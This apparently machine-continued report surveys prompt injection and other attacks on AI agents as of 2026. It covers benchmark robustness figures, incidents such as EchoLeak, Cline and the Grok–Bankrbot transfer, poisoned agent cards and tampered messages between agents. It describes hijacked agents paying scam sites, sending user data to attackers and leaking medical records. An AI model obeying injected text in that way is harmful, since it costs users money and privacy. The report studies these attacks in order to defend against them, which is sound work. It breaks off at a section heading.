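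The Decoder reports that hijacking attempts against agents that use a web browser had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. That is a very good result. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and real attackers don't pick their cases at random.

Anthropic has released several models since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 1, calls it the company's most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. The test used the same setup that users get, including a filter that can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, so the result applies to the whole product rather than to one model. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also said the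 new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's current top model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, so the figures in the table are at least one generation old.

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes it as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the scores OpenAI published in October for a related model, GPT-6 Sol: 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which comes through outside material. If these scores are the share of attacks that the model resisted, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026)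 describes the same weakness in GPT-5.6, with low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks that came through tools and outside content. An overall "prompt injection" score that combines direct and indirect attacks could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seems to be very hard to hijack with known test attacks. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one in which any attacks on the model have succeeded. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and bases its attacks on ones PromptArmor has discovered in real products. PromptArmor benefits commercially from showing that attacks still work, but even a few successes would show that the model can be hijacked despite resisting every attack in the other benchmarks.

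### Are more capable models harder to hijack?

Newer models are usually more capable and harder to hijack. Opus 5 was harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in every setting that Anthropic tested. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, shows an even larger improvement. A single attack during computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time against that model, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6.

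Comparisons between generations can't show that capability is the cause, however, because developers also change how they train models to resist injection. New generations also don't always improve much. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5 in the July comparison, at 20.0% against 20.8%.

It is fairer to compare models that one company released at about the same time. In those comparisons, the more capable model is sometimes harder to hijack and sometimes easier. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the most capable, Sol, was also the hardest to hijack. In the Arena, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) than against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). But in the next generation, attacks on browser agents without safeguards worked 80% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 55% of the time against Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 also did slightly better than Fable 5 on the Gray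 Swan benchmark (2.0% against 2.8%), although Anthropic considers Fable 5 more capable overall. That gap is small enough that it could be chance.

Across companies, the link between capability and robustness is weak. Dziemian and colleagues compared the Arena models' attack success rates with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that attack success falls in a straight line as scores rise. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance about 30% of the time, and with only 13 models the comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming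 Competition* also concludes that robustness didn't follow capability uniformly, and recommends that users compare models on security directly.

Letting a model reason before it acts doesn't reliably prevent hijacking either. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with thinking on and 35% with it off. In Anthropic's coding test, thinking cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%, but the rate for Opus 5 was slightly higher with thinking.

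Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. The Claude models in the Arena fit this explanation, since even the smallest was hijacked far less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, October 2026) adds a more recent case that fits, a marked improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

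## What has happened to agents in real use?

Attackers have hijacked agents outside the laboratory, and in at least two cases in 2026 the result was stolen money or software that people never agreed to install. Most of the well-known cases stopped short of that. A researcher found a flaw and reported it to the vendor, and nobody is known to have used it against a victim. Since news reports often call all of these "attacks", it helps to sort them by the strength of the evidence:

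- **Demonstration:** a researcher shows that an attack works, usually on a test system or their own account.
- **Confirmed vulnerability:** the vendor agrees that the flaw exists and fixes it.
- **Attempt in the wild:** someone finds an attack that a stranger has really deployed, without proof that it worked on anyone.
- **Confirmed harm:** a victim lost something, and the evidence connects the loss to a hijacked agent.

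Many of these flaws have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a CVSS score, which rates their severity from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage could follow, so even a score of 10 doesn't mean that anyone has used the flaw.

### A demonstration: Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act in a user's browser, where the user is often already logged in to email and other accounts. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another extension could start tasks in it without the user's involvement. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version then available to subscribers and confirmed the flaw.

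The extension came with nine ready-made tasks that a user could start by clicking on Anthropic's website. Three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and most recent Google document with its comments. The extension didn't check whether a person or a program had made the click, so any other extension with permission to run scripts on that website could fake one. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without a prompt. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

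Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, but Hardy's confused deputy is a closer match. Unlike in the hijacks described so far, the attacker couldn't write any text for the model. Claude would have carried out a task that Anthropic had written, at the wrong person's request. The flaw was the same whichever Claude model the user chose, so even a model that resisted every injected instruction would have given no protection. The security company LayerX had already used Hardy's term for ClaudeBleed, a related flaw it found in April that let another extension write its own instructions for Claude. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks.

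Manifold reported the fake click on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed and a complete fix was pending. The faulty code was unchanged in the July 7 version, and there was no patch as of July 14. At that point, the case was between a demonstration and a confirmed vulnerability, since Anthropic had accepted the problem but not fixed it. Manifold's published demonstration showed only that a fake click could start a task, and The Hacker News names no user who was harmed.

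Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists this as one of four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days that July. Another involved poisoned memory. Constantin treats the four as signs of one shared weakness, but at least the Chrome case had a specific cause in ordinary software. Manifold's researchers said one line of code to reject clicks made by programs would fix it.

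### Confirmed and fixed: EchoLeak and Gemini CLI

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak data from its context by sending one email. They called the vulnerability "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they believed it was the first such vulnerability found in an AI product.

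In *EchoLeak*, a later case study, Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack got past several of Microsoft's existing defences against this kind of attack in sequence, including a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and a filter that removed links. Each defence covered one step of the attack, but none stopped Copilot from reading a stranger's email in the same context as confidential company data.

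Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May and published an advisory in June that rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that customers had to do nothing and that there was no evidence of malicious exploitation. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not obtain sensitive user data. Outsiders largely have to rely on Microsoft's account because it ran the service.

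Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the "First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit". "Real-World" here describes the product, which was in wide use. Only researchers are known to have carried out the attack, and it has no known victims. EchoLeak is the best-known example of goal hijacking and the case that OWASP's launch article cited for it.

The April 2026 flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line agent, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Software teams also run the agent automatically on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss problems with it. There it might sort bug reports, which anyone can submit on a public project. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a database entry that reproduces Google's advisory, describes two separate faults.

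One of them involved prompt injection. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every tool call automatically, and in that mode it ignored any detailed list of permitted commands. A team that had allowed the agent to run a single harmless command had in effect allowed it to run any command. Google credited two people, one of them Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack*, Pillar found that instructions hidden in a bug report could have made the agent send out secret credentials. An attacker could have used these to gain full write access to the Gemini CLI code, and so to reach everyone who installed it. At least eight other Google repositories used the same vulnerable set-up.

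The other fault didn't require the attacker to influence the model. When Gemini CLI ran with no person present, it trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. An outsider who could submit files for review could therefore include settings that ran commands on the machine. Novee Security, where the other credited researcher works, said these commands ran before the agent's sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it) had started (The Hacker News, 2026).

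Google gave the 10.0 score to the advisory as a whole, but SecurityWeek attached it to the ignored list of commands and The Hacker News attached it to the trusted folder. The score does not measure how dangerous prompt injection is, because one of the two faults would have existed without prompt injection.

Google fixed both in version 0.39.1 on April 24. The automated GitHub version updates itself by default, but teams that had chosen a fixed version needed to upgrade, and Google told everyone running the agent unattended to review their settings. A later notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12537. Neither Google's advisory nor SecurityWeek's account of Pillar's work mentions a real attack. (A later section covers two further cases, one in the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit and one a set of MCP disclosures from October 2026.)

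### Attempts on live websites

Researchers have found many injected instructions on public web pages, where strangers put them for any visiting agent to read. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches were harmless, such as articles that quoted examples of prompt injection. The researchers then had Gemini judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it was out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

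Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners wanted to make AI assistants change their tone as a joke, or add useful context to a summary. Others tried to get assistants to recommend their business, or to keep agents off the site, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data and some to delete the files on the user's machine. It judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individuals, and saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

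The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google's post doesn't include the number of pages, so the absolute increase could be large or small. The search missed most social media and any injection with unusual wording. It also counted text on pages, not agents that read or obeyed it. The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of injections on live pages in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

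A few months later, the security company Zscaler found criminals using the technique to try to get money. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software and was designed to rank highly in searches. Text hidden from human visitors told agents they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them ways to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, says he suspects the criminals kept the sums small to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

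Zscaler then built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and ran it on the site with 26 different models, using no real money. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the most easily hijacked model in the Arena. Zscaler had set no spending limit and told the agent to decide for itself which tools to use, so the result applies to an agent with almost no controls.

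Another site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models treated the fake as official when Zscaler also gave them the real DeBank site. GPT-5.4 did when given the fake alongside other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when given only the fake.

The websites are good evidence that criminals are trying to rob agents, but they don't yet show that any have succeeded. Zscaler says the tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but they took place in a sandbox. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these were larger than the amounts the site asked for, so they probably came from something else. Even a payment of the right size could have come from a person, because the site showed the same demand to human visitors. *AI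 Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. However, the entry labels that text as AI-generated, and nothing in Zscaler's report supports the claim.

### Confirmed harm: Cline and Bankrbot

Something close to Pillar's scenario for Gemini CLI had happened two months earlier to Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. Cline used a Claude-powered agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown attacker reportedly hijacked this agent by prompt injection and also exploited a weakness in Cline's automated build system to obtain a credential for publishing Cline's software.

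On February 17, 2026, the attacker used the credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's computer. Cline replaced the release and cancelled the credential after about eight hours. In that time, the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations (The Hacker News, 2026).

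The attack did minor harm. Users got a program they hadn't asked for, but Cline found no evidence that the attacker had exposed their data. The attacker could have added something much worse to the same release. Cline's account confirms that someone stole and misused the credential. The hijacked agent's role is less firmly documented, since the database entry describes it only as having "reportedly" happened.

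The loss in the other case was much larger. Bankrbot is an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions requested on the social network X. It held a wallet for the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026, an X user asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. Grok posted the translation, an instruction to Bankrbot to transfer funds, and Bankrbot carried it out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts the loss at 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB, then worth about $200,000. Other estimates are nearer $150,000.

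Grok did what its user, the attacker, asked. Bankrbot made the damaging decision when it treated a public post from Grok's account as an order from the wallet's owner. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* links the loss to a transfer on a public blockchain, so the money certainly moved. It is less clear who lost it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet and only Grok's X account controlled it. About 80% of the funds were returned, and the rest was in dispute.

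Both attackers left obvious evidence, one an unexpected software release and the other a public transfer. A hijacked email assistant that hides one message from its user would leave no evidence that obvious, so the confirmed cases may not be typical.

### How often does it happen?

Nobody has a reliable count of hijacked agents. The published figures measure other things, and several come from companies that sell protection against hijacking.

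Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the security company observed. Long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive through outside content, so the researchers took the rise as a sign that indirect prompt injection was becoming more relevant in practice. The company's marketing made stronger claims. Its press release, *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), describes the rise as consistent with indirect injection becoming "a routine attack path". A headline on the page that offers the report, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, reads "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

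Check Point counted long malicious prompts, not all of which are indirect injections, and a detection does not mean that the attack would have worked. The number can also rise because customers start using agents that process longer texts, or because the company improves its detector. Three months is also a short period for a trend. The figure is reasonable evidence that Check Point's customers were receiving more suspicious material, but weak evidence of how many agents attackers hijacked.

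Prompt injection, however, would not have made the top ten in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications if OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It came first in the published list, which Cyber Security News reports weighted practitioners' votes at about 75% and incidents at about 25%. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases of vulnerabilities and AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

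OWASP attributes the low number of successful attacks in public databases to security teams that "fight injection hard". That may be true, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or if companies under-reported attacks. A company may never find out that someone hijacked its agent, and one that does has little reason to publish the fact.

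Many entries in collections of "agentic" incidents aren't hijacks. Help Net Security's report on OWASP's 2026 survey of agent security opens with a backdoor in LiteLLM, a software package that many agent frameworks depend on, although the report's headline says that prompt injection drives most failures. The package was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in three hours, and installing it was enough to cause harm, without deceiving a model. In another OWASP round-up, one of the most significant cases is a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 GB of data (SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*). The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT as their own tools. Both incidents were serious, but neither is a known case of an agent being turned against its users.

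## How can agents be deceived about who is speaking or what was said?

What an attacker can forge, alter or overhear depends on which part of the system the attacker controls. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions:

- An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page, and can affect only what the agents take in from there.
- A user-level adversary works through the normal user interface, like the person who asked Grok to translate Morse code.
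- A member adversary controls one or more of the participating agents, and can send messages with those agents' genuine credentials.
- An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the message router, the memory store or even the monitoring system.

Yang and colleagues add that an attacker's position alone doesn't determine what they can do. One person with access to a router may only be able to delay messages, while another can rewrite them. Positions can also change during an attack. If a marketplace lets anyone register an agent, an outsider can become a member by registering one.

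### When each security property fails

Without authentication, an attacker can impersonate another agent. Hossain and colleagues found that agents often recognise one another by role descriptions and the context of the conversation, and that their messages typically lack cryptographic proof of who sent them. In such a system, anyone who can write to the channel can pose as a finance agent by imitating how it writes.

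A2A handles identity outside the message. The calling agent puts its credentials in the header of each web request, and the receiving server must check them every time (Red Hat, 2025). This works well between two agents in direct contact, but in a longer chain, the last agent may be able to check only the one that called it. Yang and colleagues warn that a whole run can be unsafe even when every exchange is valid, because a summary or delegation along the way has lost the origin or purpose of the original request.

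An attacker can violate integrity, for example, by injecting instructions into an unencrypted channel, according to security vendor PointGuard AI's summary of the list entry on insecure communication, *OWASP ASI07*. The summary also mentions downgrade attacks, in which the attacker makes two agents fall back on a weaker version of their protocol.

Eavesdropping doesn't always require access to the network. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) describes a case in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and handles payments between them. CoralOS gave each agent a secret to authenticate with, but put it in the web address the agent connected to, and by default the server logged those addresses. In Louck's test, a secret appeared in the logs 138 milliseconds after the session began, and the server accepted it from someone else. Anyone who could read the logs,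 including an outside monitoring company, could therefore impersonate the agent.

In another of PointGuard AI's examples, an attacker can replay an earlier delegation so that an agent acts again on permission its owner gave for a single occasion. A common protection is a nonce, a number the sender uses only once, which lets the receiver recognise a copy. Louck found that the specification of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does not enforce the freshness of its nonces.

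A server can also accept the same payment token twice when two requests arrive at almost the same time. If it checks that the token is unused and only afterwards marks it as used, both requests may pass the check. In Louck's tests, a server with a single process handling requests never accepted a token twice. With two processes, it did so in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and marking was 0.1 milliseconds, in 57% when the gap was 2 milliseconds, and in every trial when Louck synchronised the requests.

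Finally, a genuine and recent request may exceed the sender's permission. In one version of AP2's sample code, the service that issues payment credentials checked that the user had authorised a payment, but not that the agent asking for the credentials was entitled to them. Louck put 13 of the study's 33 flaws in this class, more than in any other. A system with this kind of flaw may establish who is calling but doesn't limit what the caller can do.

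### False and hostile agent cards

An agent that delegates work over A2A uses agent cards to choose another agent and find its address, but the cards contain only what their publishers claim. The developers of AG2, a framework for building agents, warn that anyone who can replace a card could redirect the delegating agent's requests to a different server, remove an authentication requirement or advertise skills that the real agent doesn't have.

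A registry of agents creates a similar risk if its clients accept whatever it returns. Agents built with Fetch.ai's uAgents framework look up one another's addresses in a central registry. When Louck connected the real software to a fake registry, the software sent a message containing a dummy payment credential to the address it received. A real attacker would first have to take over the registry or divert traffic meant for it.

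The rightful publisher of a card can also mislead. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes an April 2025 test by a consultant at Trustwave SpiderLabs, a security team that is now part of LevelBlue. He set up a host agent that chose among four dummy agents by reading their cards. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth agent's card exaggerated its abilities, claiming it could do everything well. When he asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the host's model picked the fourth agent, even though its reasoning described the currency converter as directly relevant. An attacker running the fourth agent would have received the user's request and could have returned a false exchange rate.

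This was a single published run with an unnamed model. Besides exaggerating, the card contained an instruction to prefer that agent for every task. The model's explanation of its choice mentioned this supposed priority, so the test doesn't show that exaggeration alone would have been enough. The consultant didn't think A2A was necessarily at fault. His main advice was to secure the agents, because an attacker needs to compromise one of them or get a new one onto the host's list.

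Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, reports a test of openly hostile text in an agent card. Keysight simulated a host agent that books hotels through remote agents, whose cards it had fetched in advance. A user sent in a name, a destination, travel dates and payment card details. The host gave its model this request, all the stored cards and a list of tools. The model followed instructions hidden in the hotel agent's card. It first sent the full booking data to the attacker's address, then delegated the booking to the hotel agent as normal.

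The host's design made this attack easier. It put every stored card into the model's context, so the model read the hostile text before choosing an agent. The host could also send data to any web address. A rule allowing only known partners would have blocked this request. Keysight doesn't give a success rate or name the model, and it sells a testing product that includes this attack.

Louck did measure success rates in a similar test of eight models, with 180 trials per model. The description of a payment agent contained an instruction to pay into the attacker's wallet, and an attack counted as successful only if the model selected that wallet.

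| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of zero is surprising, given its poor results in the Arena and in Zscaler's test. But Louck used only three wordings of the attack, repeating each one 60 times per model. A model that scored zero resisted those three wordings but might not resist other hostile cards. None of the eight models is a current top model. Still, the results show that the same card can be harmless to one company's agent and very dangerous to another's.

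In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Cohen traces the danger to the step where a developer copies an outside agent's card into the instructions of the agent that delegates the work. The Agentic AI Foundation now advises developers to treat cards as untrusted input, because their text enters a model's context and they determine where the client sends its work.

### Altered messages between intact agents

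In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when every agent in a group works properly but an attacker can read and manipulate the messages going to one of them. The attacker couldn't change any agent or see how the group was organised. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, in two popular frameworks, AutoGen and Camel.

He and colleagues arranged the agents in four ways: a chain, a tree, a group where every agent could talk to every other, and a network with random connections. The agents answered science questions or wrote short programs. One set of attacks was meant to make the group give a particular wrong answer or add a harmful function to its code, and another was meant to make it refuse to help.

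The harmful function got into the final code in 73–99% of cases, depending on the framework, the arrangement and the set of programming tasks. Changing an answer was harder and succeeded in 41–93% of cases. He and colleagues suggest that other agents notice a wrong answer more easily than an extra function in a program that otherwise works. Attacks aimed at causing a refusal succeeded 64–99% of the time.

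The targeted agent's place in the speaking order made a large difference. When AutoGen agents discussed biology questions as a group, manipulating the messages to the second speaker changed the answer 44% of the time. Manipulating the messages to the third speaker, who spoke last, changed it 95% of the time, probably because no agent spoke afterwards to object.

He and colleagues also attacked two multi-agent systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, at least 76% of attacks succeeded whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, attacks on messages to the chief executive and chief product officer agents never succeeded, while attacks on the programmer's messages succeeded 60–69% of the time. ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of each phase, which seems to have left less room for an outside instruction to take effect.

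Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 with Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defence, every attack on AutoGen's programming tasks succeeded, in all four arrangements. Attacks on MetaGPT running on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 90% of the time on one set of programming tasks and 100% on the other. But the average success rates against Camel were 37% and 28% on the same two sets, where He and colleagues had found about 90%.

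The two studies used different models and attacks. Because He and colleagues' code wasn't public, Lun and colleagues had to rebuild the attack from the published description, and they warn against relying on the absolute figures. They also found no simple relationship between how a group is arranged and how well it resists. On science questions, the rate for Camel ranged from 1.4% to 89.8% across the four arrangements. The earlier conclusion by He and colleagues that chains were the most vulnerable may not hold for other models and frameworks.

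Both studies gave the attacker access to the messages from the start, so their success rates don't measure how hard that access is to get. A2A traffic normally travels over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use, which prevents someone listening on the network from reading or changing it. But HTTPS protects only one connection at a time. Lun and colleagues point out that agents in different companies often communicate through a gateway or a broker, which legitimately decrypts each message before sending it on over a new connection. An attacker who controls the gateway can alter the text there, even though both agents still have a valid encrypted connection.

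*MIRROR* is one of several follow-ups to the original experiment. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) treats tampering as a security problem in its own right and studies attackers who plan their changes over several rounds of conversation so that no single change stands out.

*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that exchange learned numerical signals instead of text. Manipulating only the links between agents was enough to make a system unsafe, even though each agent had safety training. Even without an attacker, training the links for ordinary tasks could make the system more likely to comply with harmful requests than when its agents communicated in text. A person checking for tampering would also find these signals much harder to read than English.

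### What internal messages reveal

An eavesdropper may learn more from agents' messages to one another than from their answer to the user. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare scheduling agent that sent the user a clean appointment confirmation but included the patient's complete medical record in a message to another agent.

To measure how common this is, they wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. Each had a store of private information and a list of the items the task required. For example, an agent booking an appointment needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. They counted a leak whenever a private item that wasn't on the list appeared in a message, shared memory or the final answer. They ran the scenarios on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 4,979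 valid records.

Private information leaked into the final answer in 27.2% of the multi-agent runs, into shared memory in 46.7%, and into messages between agents in 68.8%. At least one of these leaks occurred in 68.9% of runs, so nearly every run with a leak had one in its messages. Checking only the final answers would have missed about three-fifths of the runs that leaked.

These numbers depend on a strict definition of a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues count it as a leak when one part of a company's system sends unnecessary details to another part, even if no outsider sees them. Most people wouldn't call that a leak. The definition is based on data minimisation, the principle in European and Canadian privacy law that an organisation should use only the personal data it needs. The results are best read as a measure of what an eavesdropper, or anyone with access to the logs, could collect.

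Dividing the work among several agents reduced leaks in the final answer but made the hidden traffic between agents riskier. The multi-agent systems leaked private information into their final answers 27.2% of the time, compared with 43.2% for a single agent doing the same kind of task. The test covered only systems in which a coordinator assigns tasks to workers, and its models date from 2024, so newer ones may leak less.

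### Agents that buy services

Louck, of Ariel University in Israel, reported the flaws in CoralOS, Fetch.ai and AP2 in the same July 2026 study. All three are for agents that find and pay for services. CoralOS includes a marketplace and makes payments through a blockchain. Fetch.ai's framework gives each agent its own wallet. AP2 is a protocol that uses signed records, called mandates, to link the user's original intention to the final payment.

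Louck mainly argues that companies can't fix such flaws by choosing a better model. For instance, when CoralOS hires an agent through another server, it gets the payment address from that server and accepts it without checking whose wallet it is. No model takes part in that step, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would make no difference.

Louck reports a success rate of 100% wherever these flaws were tested on a running system. That rate isn't comparable with the rates for prompt injection, because it follows largely from Louck's definition of these flaws as ones that an attacker in the right position can exploit every time. It also doesn't account for the difficulty of getting into that position, which for some of the flaws means taking control of a marketplace or diverting internet traffic.

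Of the 33 findings, 11 were in CoralOS, eight in Fetch.ai's framework and 14 in AP2. Louck demonstrated 11 of the 33 on running systems and established most of the others by analysing the code. One finding combines three others, and another is a bug that can lock a Fetch.ai agent out of its own wallet after a restart, with no attacker involved. No real money moved in any of the tests. The test of payments to the wrong wallet ended when CoralOS accepted the false address, before any transfer.

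Louck reported the flaws to all three projects on July 6, 2026. Google's bug bounty programme for open-source software declined the AP2 reports because of their priority tier. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not given a final response when the study came out three weeks later. CoralOS had fixed one of its flaws in a new version, but the other ten remained.

Louck also built a program that checks traffic between agents and the services they use. It blocked most of the attacks in the traffic it checked, but 14 of the 33 flaws were in places it couldn't reach, such as a platform's files and internal calls.

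### Protocol gaps, unused options and coding mistakes

A flaw can come from the protocol's rules, from an optional protection that a developer left off, or from a mistake in the code. The source determines who has to fix the flaw and how many systems share it.

Three of AP2's 14 flaws are gaps in the specification. Besides the problem with nonces, the specification doesn't tie the email address in a request to its owner or enforce limits on who may receive a payment. Every system that follows the specification will have these gaps unless its developers add their own checks. Another three flaws are mistakes in the Python sample code that the Go version doesn't have.

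The remaining eight flaws are in both sample versions. Louck says that these, along with the three gaps in the specification, will persist "regardless of implementation", but a company that wrote its own software from the specification could avoid all eight. Many developers may still copy them, since developers often start from sample code.

In an earlier study, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2025) compared A2A with two other protocols. They found that one of these, ACP, supported digital signatures on messages but didn't make systems enforce them, which led to serious failures of integrity and confidentiality. They recommended making the signatures mandatory.

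A2A 1.0 sets firm rules but also leaves many choices open. *A2A Protocol*, an online summary of the specification, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from a gateway software vendor, describe them as follows.

| Protection | Required | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | HTTPS for systems in production | The latest version of the encryption standard (TLS 1.3) is recommended |
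| Identity of the server | | Clients should check the server's certificate |
| Identity of the caller | The server must authenticate every request | The server chooses the method, such as a key or an access token |
| Permissions | The server must authorise what a caller does | Developers write the rules |
| Signed agent cards | | Publishers may sign, and clients should verify; developers choose the algorithm and which keys to trust |

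Some of these choices are unavoidable. A protocol can't contain the rule that a travel agent may read a calendar but not the payroll, because only the company running the server knows who should have access to what. But A2A could have required card signing. Version 0.3 added a signature field, and version 1.0 specified how to create and check a signature, but signing and checking are both still optional. AG2 also leaves them off by default. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* points out that this lets an attacker pass off a forged card as genuine.

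Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, prepared with a team from Google, attributes A2A's risks to how people implement and use the protocol, not to the protocol itself. That is a fair description of a server that breaks a rule by failing to check credentials, but it fits card forgery less well. A client that accepts an unsigned card with a false address has followed every mandatory rule in the table, and may still send its user's data to the wrong agent over a properly encrypted connection.

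## Why can a message from a trusted agent still carry an attack?

A message can have all five security properties described earlier and still carry an attack. Suppose a research agent reads a web page containing an injected instruction, and the instruction ends up in the summary it sends to a purchasing agent. The summary is new, it comes from the real research agent, nobody has read or changed it on the way, and the research agent has permission to request purchases. A digital signature on the summary would also be valid, because it confirms only who sent the text and that the text hasn't changed since, not where the sender got it.

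This attack combines goal hijacking with insecure communication. The purchasing agent receives what looks like a request from a trusted agent, and nothing in the message indicates that an outsider wrote part of it.

### How a request loses its origin

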